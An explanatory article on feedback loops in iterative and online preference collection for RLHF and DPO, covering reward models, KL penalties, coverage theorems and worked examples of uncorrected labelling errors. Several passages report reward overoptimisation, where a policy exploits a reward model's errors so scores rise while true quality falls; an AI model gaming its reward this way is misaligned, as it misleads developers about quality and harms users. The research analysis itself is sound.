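# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in online and iterative preference collection

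## How does the current model come to choose its own training comparisons?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Training on large amounts of text makes a model fluent but not especially helpful, so developers add a later stage in which people compare pairs of its responses and further training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can run it once on a fixed set of comparisons, or repeatedly, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses.

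Repeated preference collection creates a feedback loop because each batch of labels changes the model, which then writes the responses that annotators label next. This loop can direct scarce human attention to the outputs that users will see, but it can also leave other outputs unlabeled, including some that people would have liked better. Which of these happens depends on details of the procedure that take some notation to describe.

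### From a comparison to a score

The *policy* is the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A *preference pair* consists of one prompt, two responses and a label saying which response is better. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because people make them more consistently than they give absolute scores, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found.

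To turn pairs into something a policy can optimise, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) concede in *RLHF Workflow* that the Bradley-Terry model may miss some of the complexity of human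 preference, but they use it, as most of the field does.

A *reward model* is an estimate of $r^*$. Developers usually copy a fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it so that the winner $y_w$ of each pair outscores the loser $y_l$. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The data pin down scores only for responses resembling those in the pairs. Everywhere else the reward model extrapolates.

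The policy then trains to score well, with a charge for straying from a fixed starting point. That starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It takes the policy's own responses, averages the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy did, and multiplies by a strength $\beta$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

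This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them 74%, 20% and 6%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives them 3%, 14% and 84%, so the rarest response becomes the most likely. Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential, so at $\beta = 0.25$, scoring a response one point too low divides its weight by about 55.

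For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy, the *direct preference optimization* or DPO loss:

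$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big], \qquad h_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

where $h_w$ is the scaled log-ratio for the winner and $h_l$ the one for the loser.

DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses the policy's log-ratio to the reference model as an implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The original form of DPO has no feedback loop because its dataset is complete before training starts. The loop appears when the policy generates the responses being compared during training.

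### One round, step by step

*On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current policy, while *off-policy* data come from any other source, such as an older checkpoint, another model or a person. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the current family of models, whereas the strict reinforcement learning definition requires the latest version.

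*Iterative RLHF* repeats the following round, which generalises the three-step cycle that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out:

1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt, some or all of them from the current policy.
3. Form pairs and drop the unwanted ones.
4. Send the remaining pairs to the labellers.
5. Combine the new labels with whatever earlier data the developer keeps, and refit the reward model.
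6. Train the policy against the new reward model, with the KL penalty, and return to step 1 with the result.

*Online DPO* shortens the cycle to a single training update. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues that runs like this:

1. Draw some prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each from the policy as it stands at that moment.
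3. Ask a labeller which is better. In this version the labeller is another language model, since human labels at every update would cost too much.
4. Update the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss, holding the reference policy fixed.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Many projects work between these two. They label a large batch, run DPO on it, and then sample the next batch from the result.

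### Where the current models select the data

In a chat, the prompt is the whole conversation so far, and the policy may have written half of it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to deployed models, choose one of two responses at each turn and continue the conversation from that response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and every one after the first depended on what the models had already written. Developers can also use a model's results to select prompts deliberately. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the reinforcement learning stage, they favoured prompts whose responses received low or widely varying reward scores. They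 did this to work on the model's weaknesses, but the reward model identifies those weaknesses, so a prompt on which it wrongly scores every response highly will tend to drop out.

The policy influences comparisons most directly through the responses it generates, because a response it is very unlikely to produce will almost never appear in a pair. The reward model can restrict the selection further. For one portion of their data, Bai and colleagues used *best-of-n* sampling, in which the system generated several candidates, most often 16, and showed the crowdworker only the one that an early reward model scored highest. If this reward model underrated a good response, a crowdworker was unlikely to see it and correct the score.

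Some developers instead draw responses from a wider range of sources. Stiennon and colleagues paired summaries from the current policy with summaries from the initial policy, human writers and baseline systems. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew the two responses from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's output probabilities. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) similarly reports using two different models to answer each prompt.

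The next step is choosing pairs, and two common rules favour opposite kinds. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, scored them with three separately trained reward models, and sent people the pairs whose scores varied most between models. This rule favours uncertain comparisons, but they called it crude and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Dong and colleagues instead rank a set of responses with one reward model and pair the best with the worst, which selects the comparison where that model is most confident. The same reward model then supplies the label, so no outside judgement enters at that point.

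Filtering continues after labelling. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and the Llama 3 team also dropped near-ties. The *Llama 2* figures show why. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7%, hardly above chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Such a filter cannot supply *informative pairs*, meaning pairs whose two responses differ in the feature whose value is in doubt. If a policy opens every answer with an apology, comparing its answers with each other cannot show whether people like the apology.

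Teams differ in how much old data they reuse. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on everything collected to date, and Dong and colleagues run DPO on the full history. *LegalDrill* (2026) formulates iterative DPO so that each update uses only the pairs from its own round. The Llama 3 team used all available data for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO. Discarding old data can make a model worse at some tasks. Up to the third version of Llama 2, Meta fine-tuned each policy only on the best samples from the version before, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reported that adding top samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but published no figures for it.

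The reference policy can also change between rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) runs three rounds and, after each, merges the current policy with earlier ones to form the next reference. The KL penalty then measures the policy's distance from a mix of its own recent versions, rather than from the original fine-tuned model alone.

### Why developers collect in rounds

Developers moved away from fixed datasets because the reward model becomes least reliable just as the policy becomes good, even though a fixed dataset might seem safer given the many ways a model can influence its own data.

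Christiano and colleagues encountered this in 2017, working with video games and simulated robots rather than text. In their system, the policy acted, people compared short clips of its behaviour, and the researchers refitted the reward model, all at the same time. When they instead collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the true goal, and the policy optimised that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless identical rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout the policy's training.

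Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts in 2020. They alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, partly to monitor label quality more closely. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a general chat assistant. They sent new models to crowdworkers roughly every week and gave the fullest explanation for doing so.

Their argument concerns *calibration*. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, when it gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 73% of the time. The reward model trained for helpfulness was very well calibrated across their data as a whole. However, when they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggested that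 good responses are harder to tell apart, that the dataset contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses have similar scores almost by definition. Of these three causes, new data most clearly addresses the shortage of examples.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against the first model while checking them with the second. The two scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first showed gains that the second did not. This is a sign of *overoptimisation*, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The gap probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data may share mistakes.

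Meta saw something similar in production with the twelfth version of its chat-character model. Its win rate over its predecessor, measured with the reward model on user traffic, was 70.7%, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. But in a live test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to training that pushed the policy into regions where the reward model had low confidence, and afterwards they treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

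The underlying difficulty is *coverage*, meaning how well the sampled data represent the responses that a good policy would give. Dong and colleagues, citing measurements by Bai and colleagues, report that a response's probability under the trained policy is on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times its probability under the starting model. Responses that are common under the trained policy would almost never appear in samples from the starting model, so no realistic amount of labelling at the start would include them.

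Bai and colleagues therefore proposed "iterated online RLHF", in which they train the best policy available, collect comparisons of its responses, mix these with the old comparisons, refit, and repeat. Over about five weeks this added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy even when dataset size was held equal. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models, 70% from best-of-n sampling, and 67% from the online phase. Better responses remained harder to rank even after the reward model had trained on comparisons of them, which suggests that the scarcity of such comparisons was only part of the problem.

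### How common the practice is now

Nobody has published a count of how many projects repeat preference collection and training, and the largest developers disclose little. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asserts that in production the pipeline is "rarely a single pass". Accounts of individual large projects support this. Llama 2 went through five RLHF versions, with labels collected in weekly batches, and Llama 3 went through six rounds. Nie and colleagues report 15 versions of their model from January 2024 onwards, trained first with online DPO and later with a different reinforcement learning loss. Lambert describes commercial labelling contracts that deliver data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, with most of the benefit expected near the end. This arrangement depends on a need for on-policy preference data, which he says is not well documented.

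Many current models are trained without this loop. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November technical report on a small model, describes one pass of DPO over a fixed dataset, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The open model OLMo 3 was trained on about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces 125,000 of them to a pool of 23 other open models, with GPT-4.1 doing the ranking. Multi-round collection is probably normal for developers with a product and a labelling budget, and optional for others.

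Those who do use it can reasonably expect either of two results. One is that fresh on-policy labels fix the errors that matter. When the reward model overrates a kind of response, the policy produces more of it, labellers see it often, and the next reward model scores it lower. On this view, errors about responses the policy never gives are harmless, because users never see those responses.

The other expectation is that the labels correct responses the policy already gives and leave the rest untested. If the reward model scores the best of the three earlier responses 0 when it deserves 2, then with $\beta = 0.25$ the policy gives that response about once in 580 times, when the optimal policy would give it 84% of the time. Under *passive exploration*, which means sampling pairs from the current policy without seeking out untested responses, about three pairs in a thousand for that prompt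 would include it. Labels on other prompts might still correct the score if the reward model generalises well. Otherwise the mistake goes uncorrected, because the policy rarely produces the response that would reveal it. Bai and colleagues had a related worry, that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied and so limits the data it can collect, and they deployed several snapshots at once as a partial answer. Dong and colleagues argue that a policy which only exploits past data learns effectively only if new information keeps arriving or the original dataset already had enough coverage, and they think the latter is unlikely in practice.

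## Which early errors does the loop correct, and which does it keep?

Organisation theorists studied part of this problem long before language models were trained on preferences. They found that if a learner keeps sampling whatever it currently rates highest, it will discover which options it has overrated but not which it has underrated. This result assumes that the learner observes how good each option is on its own. In RLHF, labellers report only which of two responses is better, and once a policy's responses have grown alike, comparing them can fail to expose even an overrated habit.

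### The hot stove effect

The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates the bias with restaurants. A diner who has one excellent meal at a mediocre restaurant comes back, eats several ordinary meals and lowers their opinion of it. But after a bad meal at a good restaurant, the diner stays away and never learns that the meal was unusual.

Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, alluding to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that any process that repeats its past successes becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. Slower or less precise adaptation weakens this bias but also makes the learner more likely to persist with poor options. Raising β in RLHF protects against the bias in a similar way. It keeps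 the policy closer to the reference policy, which usually makes samples more varied, but it lowers the reward somewhat.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that, for any sampling rule that meets two conditions, the average observed outcome of every option, including the best one, is on average no higher than the truth. The first condition is that a better record never makes the rule less likely to pick an option. The second is that when the rule passes over an option, that option's record doesn't affect which of the others it picks. The average is strictly lower than the truth whenever the number of samples depends on the outcomes seen so far.

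Their smallest example uses three coin tosses. Two fair coins get one toss each, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin with the higher score gets the third toss, or the first coin does if they tie. The first coin's expected average is then 0.4375 instead of 0.5. If it lands heads, it always gets another toss, which tends to pull its average back down. If it lands tails and the other coin lands heads, it isn't tossed again and its average stays at 0.

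*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect persists even when a low estimate only reduces sampling. This matters because a policy with a KL penalty seldom drops a response entirely. In one example, a learner draws twice from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more times if the first average was positive and once more if it was negative. A first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero. The bias disappears as samples accumulate. Ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but under Denrell's assumptions more than half of them still finish with an estimate that is too low.

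### What a comparison leaves undetermined

Each of these learners observes a payoff from the option it tries, but a preference label gives information only about the difference between two scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

To see what this means for a particular flaw, such as an invented citation, split the reward into two parts:

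$$r(x,y) = w\,f(y) + g(x,y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 if the response contains an invented citation and 0 if it does not, $w$ is the value people place on that feature (presumably negative), and $g$ covers everything else. The predicted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\big(w\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)] + g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)\big)$$

If both responses contain an invented citation, or neither does, the bracket is zero and $w$ drops out, so no number of such labels will change $w$.

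How often the bracket differs from zero depends on how much the policy's responses vary. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) models the two responses as independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, if a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses have the feature, exactly one response has it in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, and only those pairs are informative about it. That fraction is one half when $p = 1/2$ and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A rating of a single response gives information about the feature whenever the response has it, which is a fraction $p$ of the time. Ratings therefore provide the most data on the features most common in the policy's responses, while comparisons provide the most on features that still vary between responses.

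Medical evaluations give some idea of how much information about safety and accuracy a vote can leave out. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two model answers and also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The winner scored no higher than the loser on harmlessness in 46.0% of 5,168 comparisons, and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. Nearly all of these were ties, since the loser scored higher in only 4.0% of comparisons on harmlessness and 2.1% on accuracy. Many ties must have been between two good answers, but without the scores, the votes can't be used to tell these from ties between two dangerous ones. On questions about heart traces, clinicians marked 86.9% of responses as failing on accuracy. If those failures were independent, about three-quarters of the pairs would have contained two inaccurate responses. The study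 was about evaluation, but a reward model trained on the same votes would have only the information they contain.

Annotators who must pick a winner will pick one even when the two responses don't really differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges often reversed their choice on a repeat comparison if the scores they had given each response separately were nearly equal. A reward model trained on such labels may attribute them to length or layout. In the clinicians' votes, a combination of length, clarity and completeness predicted the winner slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, although clarity and completeness do make a medical answer better.

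Switching to ratings would have drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that subtle differences are hard to detect when responses are scored one at a time, while comparisons are more prone to biases towards longer responses or a particular position on the screen. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons for their consistency, which is a real advantage, but comparisons become a problem when the two responses no longer differ in the feature that is in doubt.

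### A worked example

Suppose every response to some prompt is one of two types. Type A answers immediately, and type B first asks what the user meant. The reference policy gives each half the time. People prefer B in 3 of 4 comparisons, so the true gap $r_B - r_A$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln 3}{0.25}\right) = 3^4 = 81$$

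and so gives B with probability 81/82. Responses of the same type are equally good, which makes a comparison of A with A, or B with B, a coin flip.

Collection starts from the reference policy. Half of its pairs compare A with B, so a developer needs about eight pairs to obtain four informative ones. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of B's wins divided by A's wins, which allows five outcomes:

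| B's wins in the first 4 informative pairs | Probability | Estimated gap | Policy's probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | −∞ | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7% | −ln 3 | 1/82 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 42.2% | ln 3 | 81/82 |
| 4 | 31.6% | +∞ | 1 |

In practice, limits on score size or training time prevent infinite estimates. The most likely outcome happens to give exactly the right policy. But with probability 12/256, or 4.7%, B wins only once, and the policy then outputs B with probability 1/82 instead of 81/82.

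In the next round, the developer draws both responses from this policy. The chance that a pair contains one of each type is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{82} \times \frac{81}{82} \approx 2.4\%$$

Of the next 100 pairs, about 2.4 are informative comparisons of A with B, and nearly all the rest compare A with A. B is two wins behind. Each new informative pair narrows the deficit by one with probability 3/4 and widens it by one with probability 1/4, so B gains half a win on average. B therefore needs four more informative pairs, on average, to draw level. Collecting them takes about 166 on-policy pairs if the policy stays fixed.

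If the second response in each pair comes from the reference policy instead, half the pairs contain both types, regardless of which type the current policy produces. Fifty of the next 100 pairs are then informative, and eight pairs are enough on average to erase the deficit.

Holding the policy fixed is a fairly harmless simplification. If the developer refits after every label, one more win for B raises its probability to 16/97, and more than a quarter of pairs are then informative. One more loss lowers it to 1/257, and the next informative pair then takes about 129 pairs to appear. On average, B draws level after about 130 on-policy pairs. Most of that average comes from the quarter of cases in which B also loses the next informative comparison.

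The strength of the KL penalty matters a lot. With β = 1, the same unlucky labels would leave B with a probability of 1/4, and an average of 37.5 of the next 100 on-policy pairs would be informative.

### When the overrated response takes over

In the reverse case, where B loses 3 of 4 comparisons on average, the probability that it wins 3 of the first 4 informative ones is again 4.7%. If it does, the policy produces B with probability 81/82 when it should be 1/82.

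B's undeserved lead again takes about 166 pairs to disappear. The policy produces B almost every time, so nearly all of the next 100 on-policy pairs compare B with B, and only 2.4 are informative, the same as before. Labellers might dislike almost everything they read and have no way to record it. The hot stove effect would suggest a quick correction, because the policy samples B so often.

Single ratings would correct this error quickly, because about 99 of the next 100 responses are of type B. If ratings scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.3, much smaller than the 2.2-point error in the estimated gap. This assumes that earlier ratings placed A reasonably well on the same scale. In the original case, where B was underrated, 100 ratings would include only about one rating of a B response. So the asymmetry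 holds for single ratings, and on-policy comparisons remove it by making the overrated case as slow to correct as the underrated one.

That symmetry depends on the even starting split, but many behaviours that developers worry about start out rare. The table below repeats the calculation for a B that the reference policy produces only 1% of the time, with the same errors in the estimated gap and β still at 0.25.

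| B under the reference policy | Error | Ratings of B per 100 responses | Informative pairs per 100, both on-policy | Informative pairs per 100, reference partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | underrated | 1.2 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 50% | overrated | 98.8 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 1% | underrated | 0.012 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| 1% | overrated | 45 | 49.5 | 45 |

When B starts rare, overrating it raises its share from 1% to 45%, and about half of the on-policy pairs then compare it with an alternative. This favours repeated collection because new labels arrive while the bad behaviour is still spreading. Underrating B cuts its share to about 1 in 8,000, so only about 1 in 4,000 on-policy pairs includes it.

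The favourable case also requires that the policy doesn't move too far between batches. With β = 0.1, the same overrating would take B from 1% to 99.8% of responses in a single update. Only one on-policy pair in 300 would then be informative, compared with almost 99 in 100 if the second response came from the reference policy. Using the reference policy this way works well for a flaw that training has introduced, because its responses mostly lack the flaw. It helps less with a good trait that is underrated, where it raises the share of informative pairs from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100, and it cannot supply a kind of response that the reference policy never gives.

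In theoretical work, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) also pair each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The latter warns that drawing both from the current policy can leave too little exploration at small β, even if the reference policy has good coverage. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) nevertheless proves that sampling both responses on-policy eventually identifies the best one, under assumptions that include bounded rewards. The example is consistent with both the warning and the proof. As long as the estimated gap is finite, B keeps some probability and its deficit is temporary, but the time needed to correct it grows very quickly as β shrinks.

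### Generalisation can repair an error or spread it

No developer is likely to label 166 pairs for one prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in reward modelling each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would require on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Public leaderboards have far more comparisons per item, and the one they cite had 1.7 million for 130 models. Reward models can work with so few comparisons because they predict scores from features shared by responses to different prompts, which the example leaves out.

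A reward model that shares features across prompts can correct errors caused by chance in small samples. Suppose the choice between A and B arises on 100 prompts, with four informative pairs for each. A reward model that treated every prompt separately would get the sign of the preference wrong on about five of them. One that represented asking for clarification as the same behaviour on every prompt would have 400 informative pairs, and the chance of B losing most of those is negligible. If the policy still asks for clarification on some prompts, labels from those can also restore the behaviour on prompts where it has disappeared.

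The same mechanism can spread an error from one kind of request to another. People may welcome a clarifying question when a request is vague and find it irritating when the request is precise. If most of the early informative pairs come from precise requests, the reward model may give clarifying questions lower scores on all requests. The policy then stops asking them on vague requests too, so the comparisons that would have shown that people welcome them there no longer occur. Pooling labels would not remove a bias that the labellers share, since 400 labels with the same bias only increase the reward model's confidence in it.

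Sun and colleagues also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. They argue that this is not statistically necessary, and that pairs from different prompts help when the responses to a single prompt are too alike. A developer could then compare a clarifying question from one conversation with a direct answer from another, although labellers would have to judge how well each response suited its own prompt.

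## Does sampling from the current policy narrow coverage or improve it?

In the A/B example, one unlucky batch left the policy producing very few pairs that could correct it. Several theorems bear on how general that problem is. Their conclusions differ but are compatible, because they make different assumptions about β, the number of labels and what the reward model can represent. Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can stay near its starting point for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially as β shrinks. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved that nearly the same algorithm keeps improving its own coverage and approaches the optimal policy exponentially fast. Wu and colleagues and Kang proved that a learner can do well with no deliberate exploration.

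### How much the reference policy has to cover

Theorists usually measure coverage with a probability ratio. They divide a response's probability under the policy they hope to learn by its probability under the policy that generated the data, and take the largest ratio over all responses. A ratio of 1,000 means some response is 1,000 times rarer in the data than under the policy they hope to learn.

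Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two versions of this requirement. *Global coverage* limits the ratio for every possible policy, so the reference policy must give every possible response some minimum probability. *Local coverage* limits the ratio only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage. Its counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Suppose DPO fits those two almost perfectly but gives each slightly too little probability. The missing probability must go to the third response, which is not in the dataset. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is minus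 infinity. The DPO loss does not prevent this because it depends only on responses in the dataset.

RLHF with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples. If every score lies between −R and R and the penalty has weight β, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. Only the sampling is online here, since the reward model is trained once on a fixed dataset and no new labels are collected. The theorem therefore supports sampling from the current policy to apply the penalty, but it doesn't establish whether labeling those samples helps.

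Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabelled samples, to DPO on fixed pairs. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

Local coverage can still be very poor. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the divergence can be as large as 40. A policy with that divergence could put half its probability on a response that is about $e^{80}$ times less likely under the reference policy.

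### A good response too rare to be sampled

Xie and colleagues built their example to have this kind of gap. It has one prompt and two responses, the better worth 1 point and the worse worth half a point. The reference policy gives the better response with probability $\exp(-1/(8\beta))$, and the learner can choose only the reference policy or the optimal one. The learner runs online DPO one pair at a time, refitting on all the labels so far.

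While the better response stays unsampled, every pair contains the worse response twice. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ per pair whichever policy the learner picks. The proof breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy, so the next pair comes from the same distribution as the last. The chance that this continues for $T$ rounds is still more than a third when

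$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

| β | Reference probability of the better response | Rounds for which online DPO can remain stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

A policy that always gave the better response would score 1 point minus a KL penalty of 1/8, for a total of 7/8. The reference policy has no KL penalty but scores at most 3/4, so a policy stuck there falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. In all three rows, the optimal policy gives the better response more than 99.9% of the time.

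A round in this theorem is a single pair, so the last column counts labels for one prompt. A developer who collected a million pairs in the first batch would avoid the failure even at β = 0.01. Xie and colleagues note that, by the same argument, DPO also fails with large batches and on a fixed dataset, so on-policy sampling does not cause the failure. The reference policy covers the better response poorly, and sampling from the current policy does not fix that.

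The theorem applies only to β below about 0.087, and the language-model experiments in the same paper used 0.1. Many pairs could still be wasted at that value, because the half-point gap was chosen for the proof and the argument also works for a gap of $\Delta$ points, with $\Delta/(4\beta)$ in the exponent. At β = 0.1, a two-point gap allows about 74 wasted pairs and a four-point gap about 11,000.

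### How one batch can improve the next

Kim and colleagues begin where that argument stops, with a batch large enough to contain some information about the optimal policy. They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. In each round, the learner samples $n$ pairs from the current policy and runs DPO on that round's labels alone, always relative to the original reference policy.

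Their measure of coverage compares features rather than whole responses. It is the variance of each feature across the optimal policy's responses, relative to its variance across the current policy's. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is half the share of informative pairs, so coverage compares how often the two policies would produce informative pairs.

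Let $r_k$ be a bound on the error in $\theta$ after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimum, where larger values are worse. Kim and colleagues show that

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

for some $A$ that changes little between rounds. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the error again. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

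The table shows how strong the effect can be by comparing rounds of 1,000 on-policy labels with the same number of labels collected entirely from the reference policy. It assumes $A = 1$, a starting error of 4, and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the worst case in their setting.

| Total labels | Error bound, on-policy rounds | Error bound, reference policy only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
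| 3,000 | 0.038 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.033 | 0.86 |

Sampling only from the reference policy would take about 2.8 million labels to reach an error bound of 0.033. But with only 100 labels per round, the formula gives a bound of 5.5 after the first round, which is worse than the starting value. The guarantee applies only above a threshold batch size, which is about 186 labels in this example.

In general, to reach an error of ε, a learner limited to the reference policy's samples may need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $C$ is the initial coverage. An on-policy learner needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the largest size allowed for $\theta$. Both need more labels for a smaller error, but poor coverage multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term only for the first learner. Both also need about $C$ labels before they learn anything,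 for which Kim and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues. They suggest concentrating labels in the earliest rounds, when coverage is worst, and in the last, when precision matters.

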